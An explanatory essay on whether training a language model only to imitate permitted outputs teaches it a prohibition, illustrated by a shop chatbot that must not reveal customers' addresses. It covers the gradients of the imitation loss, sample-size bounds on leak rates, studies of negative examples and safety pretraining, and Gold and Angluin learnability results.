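# What imitating only good outputs fails to teach a model about forbidden behavior

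## What it means to train a model on good outputs only

In imitation training, developers collect text that they would like a language model to produce, and adjust the model so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text. They use this method, among other things, to make models follow rules, many of which forbid certain outputs whether or not the model has been shown examples of them. Suppose a shop wants its customer-service chatbot never to reveal a customer's address to anyone else. It trains the chatbot to imitate ten thousand past conversations in which human agents followed that rule, so the training data contains no leaked addresses. Researchers disagree about how much the chatbot then learns about the rule, as opposed to how a well-behaved agent usually sounds.

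### From probabilities to imitation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that they are all positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" give probabilities of 44, 33, 15 and 8 percent. To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

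Softmax never returns exactly zero, so training can make a leaked address rare but not impossible. (Some sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens, but the model itself hasn't learned to exclude them.) If the bot leaks once in ten thousand requests for an address, a million requests produce about a hundred leaks. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. A model can therefore give a tiny probability to opening a reply with "She lives at" but a high probability to the right street once those words are in the text.

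In pretraining, developers take a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually follows at each position more probable. This produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

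Part of that further training repeats the pretraining procedure on better-chosen text. Developers write or collect prompts paired with responses they approve of, and train the model to raise the probability of those responses token by token. Doing this to a pretrained model is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

Each approved response is a demonstration, which is an example of output for the model to imitate. In the case considered here, every demonstration is permitted. Some demonstrations are more relevant to a rule than others. In one conversation, a caller asks where another customer lives, and the agent declines but offers to pass on a message. In another, the agent arranges a refund and nobody mentions an address. Both comply with the prohibition on revealing customers' addresses, but a training set of ten thousand compliant conversations might consist almost entirely of conversations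 about refunds.

A negative example is a forbidden or wrong output that is marked as bad in training by a label, a penalty or a comparison with a better output. For the shop, it could be the caller's question followed by "She lives at 14 Alder Road", with that reply marked as bad. Preference training, which usually comes after SFT, provides negative examples by pairing rejected responses with accepted ones.

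How bad examples are marked in the training data makes a great difference. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on vulnerable code wrapped in warnings against its use wrote vulnerable code 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent after training on the code without warnings and 16.7 percent at baseline. All the outputs of the warning-trained models also reproduced the warning format. Imitation training raises the probability of whatever text it is given, including warnings.

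A "positive" example is any text that the model is trained to imitate, whether or not it keeps the rule. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) observe in *The Cringe Loss* that standard training treats all of its data as positive examples, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) likewise describes pretraining as exposure to positive examples only. A forum post that publishes a stranger's address is a positive example in pretraining, although the shop forbids exactly that. Training on good outputs only adds the condition that every text the model imitates also keeps the rule.

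### What "learning a prohibition" can mean

The shop's managers might say the bot has learned the rule because it hardly ever gives out an address. In this sense, learning means rarely producing the forbidden output, and we can measure it by counting leaks. This matters most to the customers, but the count is weak evidence of what the model has learned, because things outside the model can change it. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, an operator can cut the probability of "that" from 8 percent to 2 percent without changing the model, by setting the temperature (the number that divides every logit before the softmax step) to 0.5. A month with few awkward callers would also lower the number of leaks.

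Recognizing a violation is a separate ability. To test it, researchers can show the model a transcript in which an agent reads out a customer's address and ask whether the agent broke a rule. They can also test for recognition without asking the model, by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity to see whether that activity differs between violations and harmless text.

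A model's ability to recognize harmful content doesn't always change in step with its behavior. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 text models after further fine-tuning, with sizes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but in all 138 models a probe could still detect from the internal activity whether a request was harmful. Jurafsky and Martin report that models whose training text has gone through a toxicity filter produce somewhat less toxic text but are also worse at detecting toxicity, which a developer who looked only at the output would miss.

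In the most demanding sense, the model avoids the forbidden behavior in new situations because of the rule. A caller might ask for directions from the station to a customer's house, a spreadsheet of last week's deliveries, or a French translation of a file with an address at the top. These requests don't resemble "Where does she live?", but the rule forbids fulfilling any of them. A bot that refuses whenever the word "address" appears doesn't meet this standard. It will leak less, but it will also refuse a logged-in customer who wants to check her own delivery details.

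*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that when developers add safe demonstrations during fine-tuning, the gains in safety shrink as the set grows, while the model refuses harmless requests noticeably more often. A small set balanced across kinds of behavior and categories of harm did better. A test of whether a model has learned what is forbidden therefore has to include both unfamiliar violations and permitted requests that look like violations.

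### A model that never met a violation, and a model that met many

Training on "good examples only" can mean two things, and people often cite results about one in arguments about the other. In positive-only pretraining, the developer removes forbidden text from the data before training starts, so the model is never trained on a violation. In positive-only fine-tuning, the developer first trains the model on ordinary web text, which includes violations, and then fine-tunes it on compliant text alone.

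Nearly all systems in use have the second history. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that most pretraining relies on simple filters, such as lists of web addresses and profanities, that remove only a small amount of harmful content. Jurafsky and Martin add that filters do not remove all the phone numbers and email addresses in web corpora. So by the time the shop fine-tunes its bot, the model has already trained on plenty of leaked personal details, as well as privacy policies, news stories about stalkers and angry posts from people whose details somebody published. Ten thousand polite conversations have to connect the shop's situation with this material, but they do not have to teach the model what a leak is.

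Experiments in pretraining models only on safe text have had discouraging results when the aim is to change behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and pretrained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. They then gave each model the same instruction training, which included some safety examples, and fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics data. The model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, while the model pretrained only on the safest category complied with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that isn't exposed to unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. That is a plausible explanation for the five-point gap, but such strict selection also removes much ordinary knowledge, and the safety examples meant that the model pretrained on the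 safest text had seen some harmful requests before the test.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of clean text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which ranged from none to a quarter of the total. More 4chan made the base models' output more toxic, but it also made the models steadily better at detecting toxicity. A moderate share of 4chan made them easier to correct. When Li and colleagues steered the models' internal activity away from toxicity during generation, these models ended up less toxic than the model trained on no 4chan.

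By contrast, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report a strong result for filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed text on hazardous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the knowledge, did no worse on unrelated tests, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining on the missing subject. To reconcile this with the toxicity findings, they hypothesize that filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, but fails against propensities such as toxicity or readiness to comply with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge.

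Filtering pretraining text works well for only one part of the address rule. A model whose training text never contained a customer's address cannot recite it from memory, so filtering prevents that kind of leak very well. But a customer-service bot has the customer's record in its prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information once it appeared there. The shop needs to control the bot's tendency to pass on an address it has just received, and filtering pretraining text does little to change that.

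### Whether good examples can be enough

Does a model learn a prohibition by imitating only permitted outputs, or must it be shown violations, penalised for committing them, or told the rule?

One view is that training must include violations and penalize them. An OpenAI post explains that telling valid statements from invalid ones is doubly hard without any examples labelled invalid. The paper behind the post, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows that the usual training objectives would lead a model to generate errors even if the training text contained none. Adolphs and colleagues argue from experience that problems such as toxicity persist even with very large amounts of positive data, and that a relatively small amount of negative data reduces them.

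Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared training with and without wrong answers on school science questions. Fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on up to 6,615 correct answers raised its accuracy from 60 to 66 percent. Correct answers became more probable, but the probability of plausible wrong ones hardly fell. When Hamdan and Yuret also trained a second copy on wrong answers and subtracted its scores from those of the first, accuracy reached 81 percent. Wrong answers that closely resemble right ones helped most, such as "salt water" when the question asks for a compound and the answer is "table salt". In the shop example, the equivalent would be an agent who refuses to give an address but confirms the name of the street. The method works only for choosing among given answers, and a wrong quiz answer is not quite the same as a forbidden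 one, so the result applies to prohibitions only by analogy.

The opposing view is that well-chosen good examples are enough because pretraining has already supplied the rest. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* presents the best-known version, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a style of response, so a rather small set of examples should be enough. Lambert rejects this as a general account of later training because a few thousand examples improve results on a narrow set of evaluations but often don't improve harder abilities. This objection is about what a model can do, and applies less directly to whether a model avoids saying something it could easily say.

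Some evidence for this answer comes from the work by Maini and colleagues described earlier. When they supplemented their safest text with rewritten versions of harmful pages, dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and essays on why certain acts are wrong, compliance with harmful requests fell from 43.8 to 20.0 percent. Everything they added was permitted text for the model to imitate, since the dialogues contained forbidden requests but no forbidden replies.

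In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a model on bad medical advice, which tends to cause misbehavior on unrelated subjects too. Replacing some of the bad answers with corrected ones reduced that wider misbehavior more than deleting the same answers did, so the good demonstrations had an effect beyond removing bad ones. Because the other bad answers stayed in the training set, the experiment doesn't show whether good demonstrations are enough on their own.

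The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest about whether fine-tuning gives a model new knowledge. Hamdan and Yuret doubt that a few hundred wrong answers could have taught their model much science. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge and the negative examples made it usable. If they are right, the dispute about fine-tuned models is over which kind of example can make existing knowledge affect behavior.

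The answer may also depend on the rule. OpenAI notes that large models rarely misspell words or leave brackets open, even though nobody labels misspellings for them, because spelling follows consistent patterns. They still invent people's birthdays, because no pattern predicts a birthday. A prohibition is more like spelling if good text shows it as a consistent pattern. The shop's rule partly fits this description, since competent agents do not recite strangers' addresses. But the rule also allows an agent to tell a customer her own address and forbids telling it to a man who says he is her husband. Ten thousand good conversations show that distinction only if they include both kinds of caller.

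## What the imitation loss rewards and what it leaves alone

Imitation training computes a loss at each token of a demonstration. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token the demonstrator used and log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.105 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.61. The loss for a whole reply is the sum over its tokens, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

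Although only the demonstrated token appears in this formula, the loss does push down the logits of forbidden outputs, but it does the same to every other output that the demonstrator didn't use. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) write in *ORPO* that the loss gives "no direct penalty" to the logits of tokens outside the demonstrated answer, which isn't quite right.

### One demonstration and two alternatives

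The probability p depends on every logit, because softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary. If z_d is the logit of the demonstrated token, the loss is

−log p_d = −z_d + log(e^z_1 + e^z_2 + … + e^z_V),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The second term contains all the logits. Differentiating gives a slope of p_d − 1 for the demonstrated token and p_j for every other token j, a result that *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) also derives. Training moves each logit against its slope. The demonstrated logit therefore rises in proportion to 1 − p_d, the probability it still lacks, and every other logit falls in proportion to the probability that its token currently has.

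Suppose a caller asks the shop's chatbot where another customer lives, and each of three possible replies is a single token. Reply A declines and offers to pass on a message, as the agent in the demonstration did. Reply B declines and suggests writing to the shop, which the rule also permits. Reply F gives the address. The table shows one training step of size 1, assuming each logit can move freely.

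| Reply | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.914 | +1.6% |
| B (permitted, not demonstrated) | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.068 | −15% |
| F (forbidden) | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.018 | −10% |

The harmless reply B loses proportionally more than the forbidden reply F because it started with more probability. Most of F's loss comes from A taking a larger share of the total, which would reduce even a reply with near-zero probability by about 8 percent in this step. If the shop's rule forbade B and permitted F instead, the same demonstration would produce the same numbers.

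Repeating the demonstration weakens the model's preference for B over F. B starts out four times as likely as F. It is only about twice as likely after nearly sixty steps, when A's probability reaches 0.99, and 1.4 times as likely after about 650 steps, when A's probability reaches 0.999. B and F are both rare by then, which may be all the shop wants. But if A later becomes unavailable, for instance because the caller has already turned down the offer of a message, the model will favor the harmless B less strongly than it did before training.

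The step counts also reflect how the push on F weakens as F becomes less likely. Each step lowers F's logit in proportion to F's probability, so a reply with probability 0.0001 gets a push of 0.0001. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* reports the same pattern in actual fine-tuning runs, where the pushes on demonstrated and undemonstrated tokens both shrank as the demonstrated tokens became more probable. This makes imitation training stable, but it also makes the remaining probability of a forbidden output slow to disappear.

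If the demonstrations include more kinds of good reply, training no longer penalizes B for being absent from the data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers the general case, in which the demonstrations contain different tokens in different proportions. The slope for each logit is then the model's probability for that token minus the token's share of the demonstrations. If agents gave reply A in 90 percent of such calls and B in 10 percent, the average step would leave A's logit unchanged, raise B's by 0.02 and lower F's by 0.02. If the demonstrations covered every permitted reply in the right proportions, the model with the lowest possible loss would never break the rule.

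The push on F's logit is still 0.02, however. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines negative learning as the part of a training objective that lowers the likelihood of selected outputs. Imitation has no such part, since it selects only the output to raise. Unlikelihood and preference losses can select F as an output to lower, and they change these three probabilities quite differently.

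### Good replies can hold up similar bad ones

In a real network, logits can't change independently, because the same parameters produce them for all tokens in all contexts. A change that makes one reply more probable therefore also affects others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) splits the effect of a training step into three factors. One is the gap between the model's prediction and the demonstration, which is the slope calculated above. Another is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a parameter change made for one text also changes the logits for another. The third converts changes in logits into changes in probability.

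They illustrate the kernel with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. When the network trains on a picture of a 4, it also becomes more likely to answer "4" for a picture of a 9, because the two look alike. It hardly changes its answer for pictures that look nothing like a 4.

The same thing can happen to F. Suppose nine-tenths of any push on A's logit also reaches F's, and vice versa, because both replies begin with the same courteous sentence and mention the same customer. F's logit then rises by 0.07 instead of falling by 0.02, because the upward push from training on A outweighs the direct downward push on F. After the step, F still has a probability of 0.020, while B, which shares nothing with A in this example, has dropped to 0.069.

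Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 5,000 preferred answers from each of two datasets in which every question also has a less preferred, "rejected" answer. During training, they regularly measured the probability the models assigned to the preferred answers and to other texts. The preferred answers became steadily more probable. The rejected answers, which were not used in this training, became slightly more probable at first and then less probable. Random strings of words became less probable from the start.

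Their explanation is that the indirect upward push is strongest early in training, when the model still predicts the demonstrations badly. As its predictions improve, that push weakens, and the general downward push on everything else outweighs it. Text that resembles no demonstration gets only the downward push.

In a pilot experiment, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred answers alone, and the log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the preferred ones. Some rejected answers ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts. They attributed the rise to the lack of a penalty on rejected answers, but shared parameters explain it better, because if the logits had been free parameters, the rejected answers would have become less probable.

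The rejected answers in these experiments were milder than rule violations. They were the ones a judge liked less, and Ren and Sutherland remark that in many cases both answers are reasonably good. A rise in the probability of a rejected answer may therefore be a useful side effect of learning to write decent answers. The effect on a prohibited answer depends on how similar it is to the demonstrations in terms of the model's parameters, which may not match how similar they are in meaning. Ren and Sutherland found that their models treated all answers written by ChatGPT as very similar, however different the content. If that holds more widely, training on thousands of demonstrations in the tone of a well-trained agent could make the model more likely to give out an address in the same tone.

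Ren and Sutherland also tracked how probable the model found a preferred answer from the training set when it was paired with the wrong question. The probability of these mismatched answers kept rising throughout training, because the model was also learning them as answers to the right questions. They offer this as an explanation for some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with material from another. The shop's conversations include agents reading a logged-in customer's own address back to her, which the rule allows. By the same mechanism, training only on permitted replies like these could make the bot more likely to break the rule by reading out an address when somebody else is asking. Ren and Sutherland didn't test a case like this.

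### A rare leak costs almost nothing

Suppose one model never leaks an address, and a second model is identical except that, with probability ε, it leaks one instead of giving its normal reply. The second model gives every permitted reply 1 − ε times the probability that the first one does. Its loss on each clean demonstration is therefore higher by −log(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. For a model that leaks once in 10,000 conversations, the increase is about 0.0001 nats per conversation.

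Other improvements reduce the loss far more than eliminating a one-in-10,000 leak does. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, fine-tuning raised the average log-probability of a preferred answer from about −130 to about −90. That gain of 40 nats per answer is 400,000 times the gain from eliminating the leak. Almost any small improvement in predicting how agents phrase a greeting or spell a product name would also reduce the loss by more.

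Even frequent violations can raise the imitation loss only slightly. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, consider a good image model mixed with pure noise, so that 99 percent of the mixture's pictures are noise. The mixture still gives every real picture at least one-hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its loss can rise by no more than log 100, or about 4.61 nats, per picture. For color pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats, so one could hardly tell from the loss that almost all of the mixture's output was noise.

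This argument is about judging a model by its loss. Training can still correct frequent leaks, because the loss from leaking is concentrated on the token where the leaking reply diverges from the permitted one. If the bot leaked 99 percent of the time in some situation, the demonstrated token there would have a probability of at most 0.01, and the gradient on its logit would have a magnitude of at least 0.99, close to the maximum. A few demonstrations of that situation would change the behavior quickly. When leaks are rare, both the loss and the gradient are small.

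The loss also penalizes a model much more for giving a demonstrated reply almost no probability than for giving some probability to replies nobody demonstrated. Theis and colleagues showed the effect on a model too simple for its data by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to points from several clusters. The fit with the best average likelihood covered all the clusters and put a lot of probability on the empty regions between them. Language models are far more flexible than a bell curve, but under this loss, any model that can't represent the boundary between permitted and forbidden replies exactly will tend to include too much.

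OpenAI's "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves a more precise version of this for pretraining. A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would predict ordinary text badly. The loss favors calibration: if the total probability of all texts the model rates above some threshold doesn't match how often those texts occur in the data, rescaling it would lower the loss. A model's error rate is therefore at least about twice the rate at which its own probabilities misclassify texts in an equal mix of valid texts and random errors, less two correction terms that are often small. The theorem holds for any set of outputs counted as errors, so the set can include forbidden ones. If the model's probabilities separate leaks from permitted replies well, the bound is close to zero and imitation may be enough; otherwise, a calibrated model will produce some leaks.

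All these figures are averages over the training data, and a rule may matter in only a small part of it. Suppose one conversation in 200 includes a request for someone else's address, and the bot gives out the address in a tenth of those. The extra loss is about 0.105 nats in conversations with such a request, but only about 0.0005 averaged over all conversations. An engineer watching the average would not notice the leaks.

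*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) addresses this problem by replacing the average with a requirement on each example. In its safety experiment, the probability of a refusal has to exceed a threshold on every harmful prompt and stay below another threshold on every harmless one. Each training example has its own weight, which grows while the model fails the requirement on that example. Across three tasks with small language models, the method reduced the worst violations while largely preserving performance. Somebody has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless, but the method doesn't need any forbidden replies. Some of the weakness of imitation training therefore comes from averaging, and developers can correct that part using good outputs alone.

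### What 10,000 clean conversations can certify

The shop's agents may occasionally leak an address even though none of the 10,000 conversations contains a leak. If they leak with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains no leak is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.0003. So the clean sample rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only leak rates above about 3 in 10,000. A bot that copied the agents perfectly could leak at that rate, or 300 times in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one in a million, the shop would need about three million clean conversations.

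When no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect, drug safety researchers likewise take 3 divided by the number of patients as the upper limit for its risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that this also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group. For the shop, the relevant subgroup is the conversations in which an agent had an opportunity to break the rule. If only 50 of the 10,000 callers asked for another customer's address, the clean record rules out only leak rates above about 6 percent among such callers.

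The imitation loss can't penalize a leak rate more heavily than the demonstrations count as evidence against it. An agent who leaks on average once in 10,000 conversations has a 37 percent chance of producing 10,000 clean ones, compared with 100 percent for an agent who never leaks. That is a difference in log-probability of one nat. A model with the same leak rate also incurs one nat of extra loss over a training set of 10,000 clean conversations, because each conversation adds about 0.0001 nats.

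If a supervisor deletes every leak from the records before training, the 3-in-10,000 bound no longer applies, because the remaining records aren't a random sample and can't be used to estimate how often the agents leaked. The deletion reflects the shop's rule, but the model trains only on the conversations that remain. If careful agents would have produced the same conversations, the training is the same too.

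A model that treated anything absent from the demonstrations as forbidden would reject good replies too. OpenAI's paper shows why, using an estimate due to Alan Turing. The share of items that occur exactly once in a sample is an estimate of the probability that the next item will be new. In 10,000 customer-service conversations, practically every reply longer than a greeting occurs once, so the next good reply will almost certainly be missing from the data, just as a leak is. To treat an unseen refund differently from an unseen leak, the model has to rely on similarities between texts, which it learned to recognize mostly in pretraining. More conversations would tighten the bound on the agents' leak rate, but some limits remain even with unlimited data.

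### An experiment with right and wrong answers

The calculations suggest that imitation should have the most trouble with bad outputs that closely resemble good ones. Hamdan and Yuret's experiment on school science questions can test this because it measured right and wrong answers separately. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on right answers and another on wrong answers, then subtracted the second version's scores from the first's. The scores are log-probabilities, so the difference is a log-likelihood ratio. To train the wrong-answer version, they picked an incorrect option at random for each question.

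Both versions trained on the ordinary imitation loss, so the wrong-answer version learned to imitate "salt water" like any other demonstration. The information that this answer was wrong came only from Hamdan and Yuret, who sorted the answers into two sets and put a minus sign in front of one of the scores.

They repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the best continuation of a short text. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

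| Model | Test | Before fine-tuning | Right answers only | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC (science) | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

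The two Instruct models had already learned to follow instructions. Further training on right answers barely helped them, and it made them slightly worse on HellaSwag. The likelihood ratio helped in all six cases.

Most of the improvement came suddenly. Training Mistral-7B on 128 wrong answers instead of 64 added nearly 15 percentage points on the science questions, with only eight more parameter updates. Doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. Hamdan and Yuret also left out the right answers and compared the wrong-answer version with the untouched base model. The results were similar to those with the right answers included, so thousands of good demonstrations had contributed very little to the final score.

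To find out why, they measured how the probabilities of different kinds of answer changed on test questions that neither version had trained on, so any change had to come through shared parameters. The right-answer version barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong answers, but it did lower the probability of text from an unrelated test. This fits Ren and Sutherland's account, in which training on an answer supports whatever resembles it. The wrong-answer version made plausible wrong answers much more probable and right answers less probable, even though its fine-tuning data contained no right answers. This supports their view that the base model already had the knowledge.

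The near misses that helped most were wrong options for the same question. Answers taken from other questions or a different test helped less. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) builds on this result by training a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then using those answers as negative examples.

These results may not carry over to prohibitions, for two reasons. First, the likelihood ratio only ranks given answers and is hard to use for generating text. A shop could use it to check a draft reply, but the experiment doesn't show that the bot would write fewer bad drafts. Second, choosing the best of four options is easier than avoiding every forbidden sentence that a language allows.

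The other reason is that part of the gain may not come from learning what is wrong. A language model's probability for an answer depends on its wording as well as its content. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for probability even when they mean the same thing, so a correct answer can score lower than a wrong one with more common wording. They adjusted each option's score for how likely that option was given the task in general. This made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models more accurate on various multiple-choice tests without any training on wrong answers. Subtracting a second model's score could have a similar effect, because both models give common phrases higher scores and the subtraction cancels this out.

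One of Hamdan and Yuret's comparisons suggests how large this effect might be. When they trained the wrong-answer version on HellaSwag endings, so that a question about chemical compounds was paired with "is playing the piano", accuracy still reached about 70 percent. Such answers can't teach a model anything about mistakes in chemistry. Training on them accounts for about 4 of the 15 points between 66 and 81 percent, and a likely cause is that it cancels the model's preferences for wording.

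The other 11 points did depend on wrong answers from the science test. Some of that gain could still come from style, if people who write multiple-choice tests make their wrong options sound alike. But wrong answers taken from other science questions would have the same style, and they helped less than wrong answers to the question being asked.

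## What can be inferred in principle from permitted examples

Ten thousand clean conversations are too few to show that the shop's agents never leak an address. With an endless supply, every permitted reply would eventually appear, however rare. Learning theorists have studied this idealized case since the 1960s. They found that a learner sometimes can't work out what is forbidden, even from endless permitted examples, but that it can produce permitted output without working this out.

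One small example illustrates all of these results. The possible items of output are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. An item can be a whole conversation, so an address may be permitted in one item, where a customer asks for her own, and forbidden in another. The learner knows that one rule book from a given list is in force, but not which one. The list contains the open rule book, which forbids nothing, and, for each item, a rule book that forbids only that item.

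### Naming the rule book

In 1967, E. Mark Gold described learning from permitted examples as a game, which *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) restates in modern terms. A demonstrator secretly picks a rule book and shows permitted items one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually show every permitted item. After each item, the learner guesses the rule book and isn't told whether it is right. The learner identifies the rule book in the limit if, from some finite point on, its guess is right and never changes. It doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

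If the learner knew that exactly one item was forbidden, it could succeed by always naming the lowest-numbered item it had not yet seen. If the forbidden item is number 40, items 1 to 39 all eventually appear, and from then on the learner names item 40, because that item never appears.

If the list includes the open rule book, which forbids nothing, no learner can identify every rule book on it. A demonstrator can hold back item 1 and show items 2, 3, 4 and so on. If this went on forever, item 1 would be the forbidden one, so a successful learner must eventually name it as forbidden. The demonstrator then shows item 1 and holds back the lowest-numbered item that has not yet appeared, repeating the process each time the learner names the missing item. Every item eventually appears, so the open rule book is the correct one, but the learner has named a wrong rule book infinitely many times.

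Permitted examples can never prove that nothing is forbidden, because infinitely many items always remain unseen and any of them could be the exception. But a single labelled violation is enough to identify the rule book, since if the demonstrator marks item 40 as forbidden, only one rule book on the list fits.

Gold also considered a demonstrator who shows every item, permitted or not, with a correct label. The learner can then name the open rule book until a violation appears, and switch. Labels make identification possible for any countable list of rule books, meaning one whose entries can be numbered, even if it is infinite. The learner names the first rule book that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong rule book earlier in the list than the true one disagrees with it about some item, and the learner rules it out once that item appears. Permitted items alone can't rule out a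 rule book whose only error is permitting too much. The open rule book, for example, permits everything the others permit, so no permitted item contradicts it.

### Angluin's tell-tales

In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that a learner can identify every rule book on a list from permitted examples if and only if each one has a tell-tale. A tell-tale is a finite set of items that the rule book permits and that no stricter rule book on the list permits in full. One rule book is stricter than another if it permits only part of what the other permits.

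In the example, no rule book on the list is stricter than the one that forbids only item 40, so even the empty set is a tell-tale for it. The open rule book has no tell-tale, because any finite set of items leaves out some item, and the stricter rule book that forbids only that item permits everything in the set.

When every rule book has a tell-tale, the learner can name the first one on the list that permits everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A rule book that forbids some permitted item drops out when that item appears. One that is too permissive never qualifies, because its tell-tale includes an item that the true rule book forbids, and the demonstrator never shows that item. If some rule book has no tell-tale, the demonstrator can again hold items back, following a stricter rule book until the learner names it and then showing something more. *Differentially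 Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) adds that the learner needs a way to obtain the tell-tales, a condition that summaries of the theorem sometimes omit.

Whether good examples are enough therefore depends on what else the learner considers possible. Suppose it knew that only items 1 to 50 could be forbidden. Those fifty items would then be a tell-tale for the open rule book, and seeing all of them would prove that nothing was forbidden. Any finite list of rule books is identifiable in the limit, although Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that no fixed number of examples guarantees a correct answer. With only two candidates, the open rule book and the one forbidding item 40, the demonstrator can show a million other items first, and the learner has to assume that item 40 is forbidden until it appears.

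Pretraining has presumably narrowed the model's list of candidate rules a great deal, since few texts describe rules that forbid a single arbitrary conversation. The shop would benefit if the remaining candidates differed over situations that appear in its transcripts, but we can't determine from Angluin's theorem whether they do.

### Producing permitted items without knowing the rule

Kleinberg and Mullainathan adapted Gold's game to a learner that, like a chatbot, has to produce outputs rather than name a rule. After each example, the learner outputs an item that the demonstrator has not yet shown, and again gets no feedback. It generates in the limit if, from some finite point on, all its outputs are permitted. Every rule book has to permit infinitely many items, or the learner would run out of new ones to output.

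The learner can do this easily in the example by outputting the lowest-numbered item that neither it nor the demonstrator has produced. If item 40 is forbidden, the learner outputs it only once, because it never repeats itself, and all its other outputs are permitted. If nothing is forbidden, it makes no mistakes. The learner must keep track of its own outputs, though. If it avoided only the demonstrator's items, it would reach item 40, which the demonstrator never produces, and output it forever.

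The careful learner never knows the rule, yet it makes at most one mistake. It stores only a list of items, and it stops producing item 40 for the same reason it stops producing item 39. The list doesn't mark which of the two is a violation. An observer would count no violations after the single mistake, just as with a learner that knew the rule. Compliant output therefore doesn't require representing the boundary between what is permitted and what is forbidden.

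The mistake can also come very late. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) separates the number of mistakes a learner makes from the time of its last one. If item 1,000,000 is the forbidden one, the learner may produce 999,999 permitted outputs before its only violation. For a finite list of N rule books, the paper gives a method that makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or ten for 1,024 rule books. Each rule book starts with a weight of one, and the learner outputs the unseen item whose permitting rule books have the greatest total weight. When the next example arrives, the learner discards the rule books that forbid it, then doubles the weight of any remaining ones that forbid the learner's last output. Every mistake doubles the weight of the true rule book, but the total weight never rises above N, so there can be at most log₂ N mistakes. On infinite lists,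 the number of mistakes can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the true rule book's position, but only if the learner gives up earlier guarantees about when the last mistake happens.

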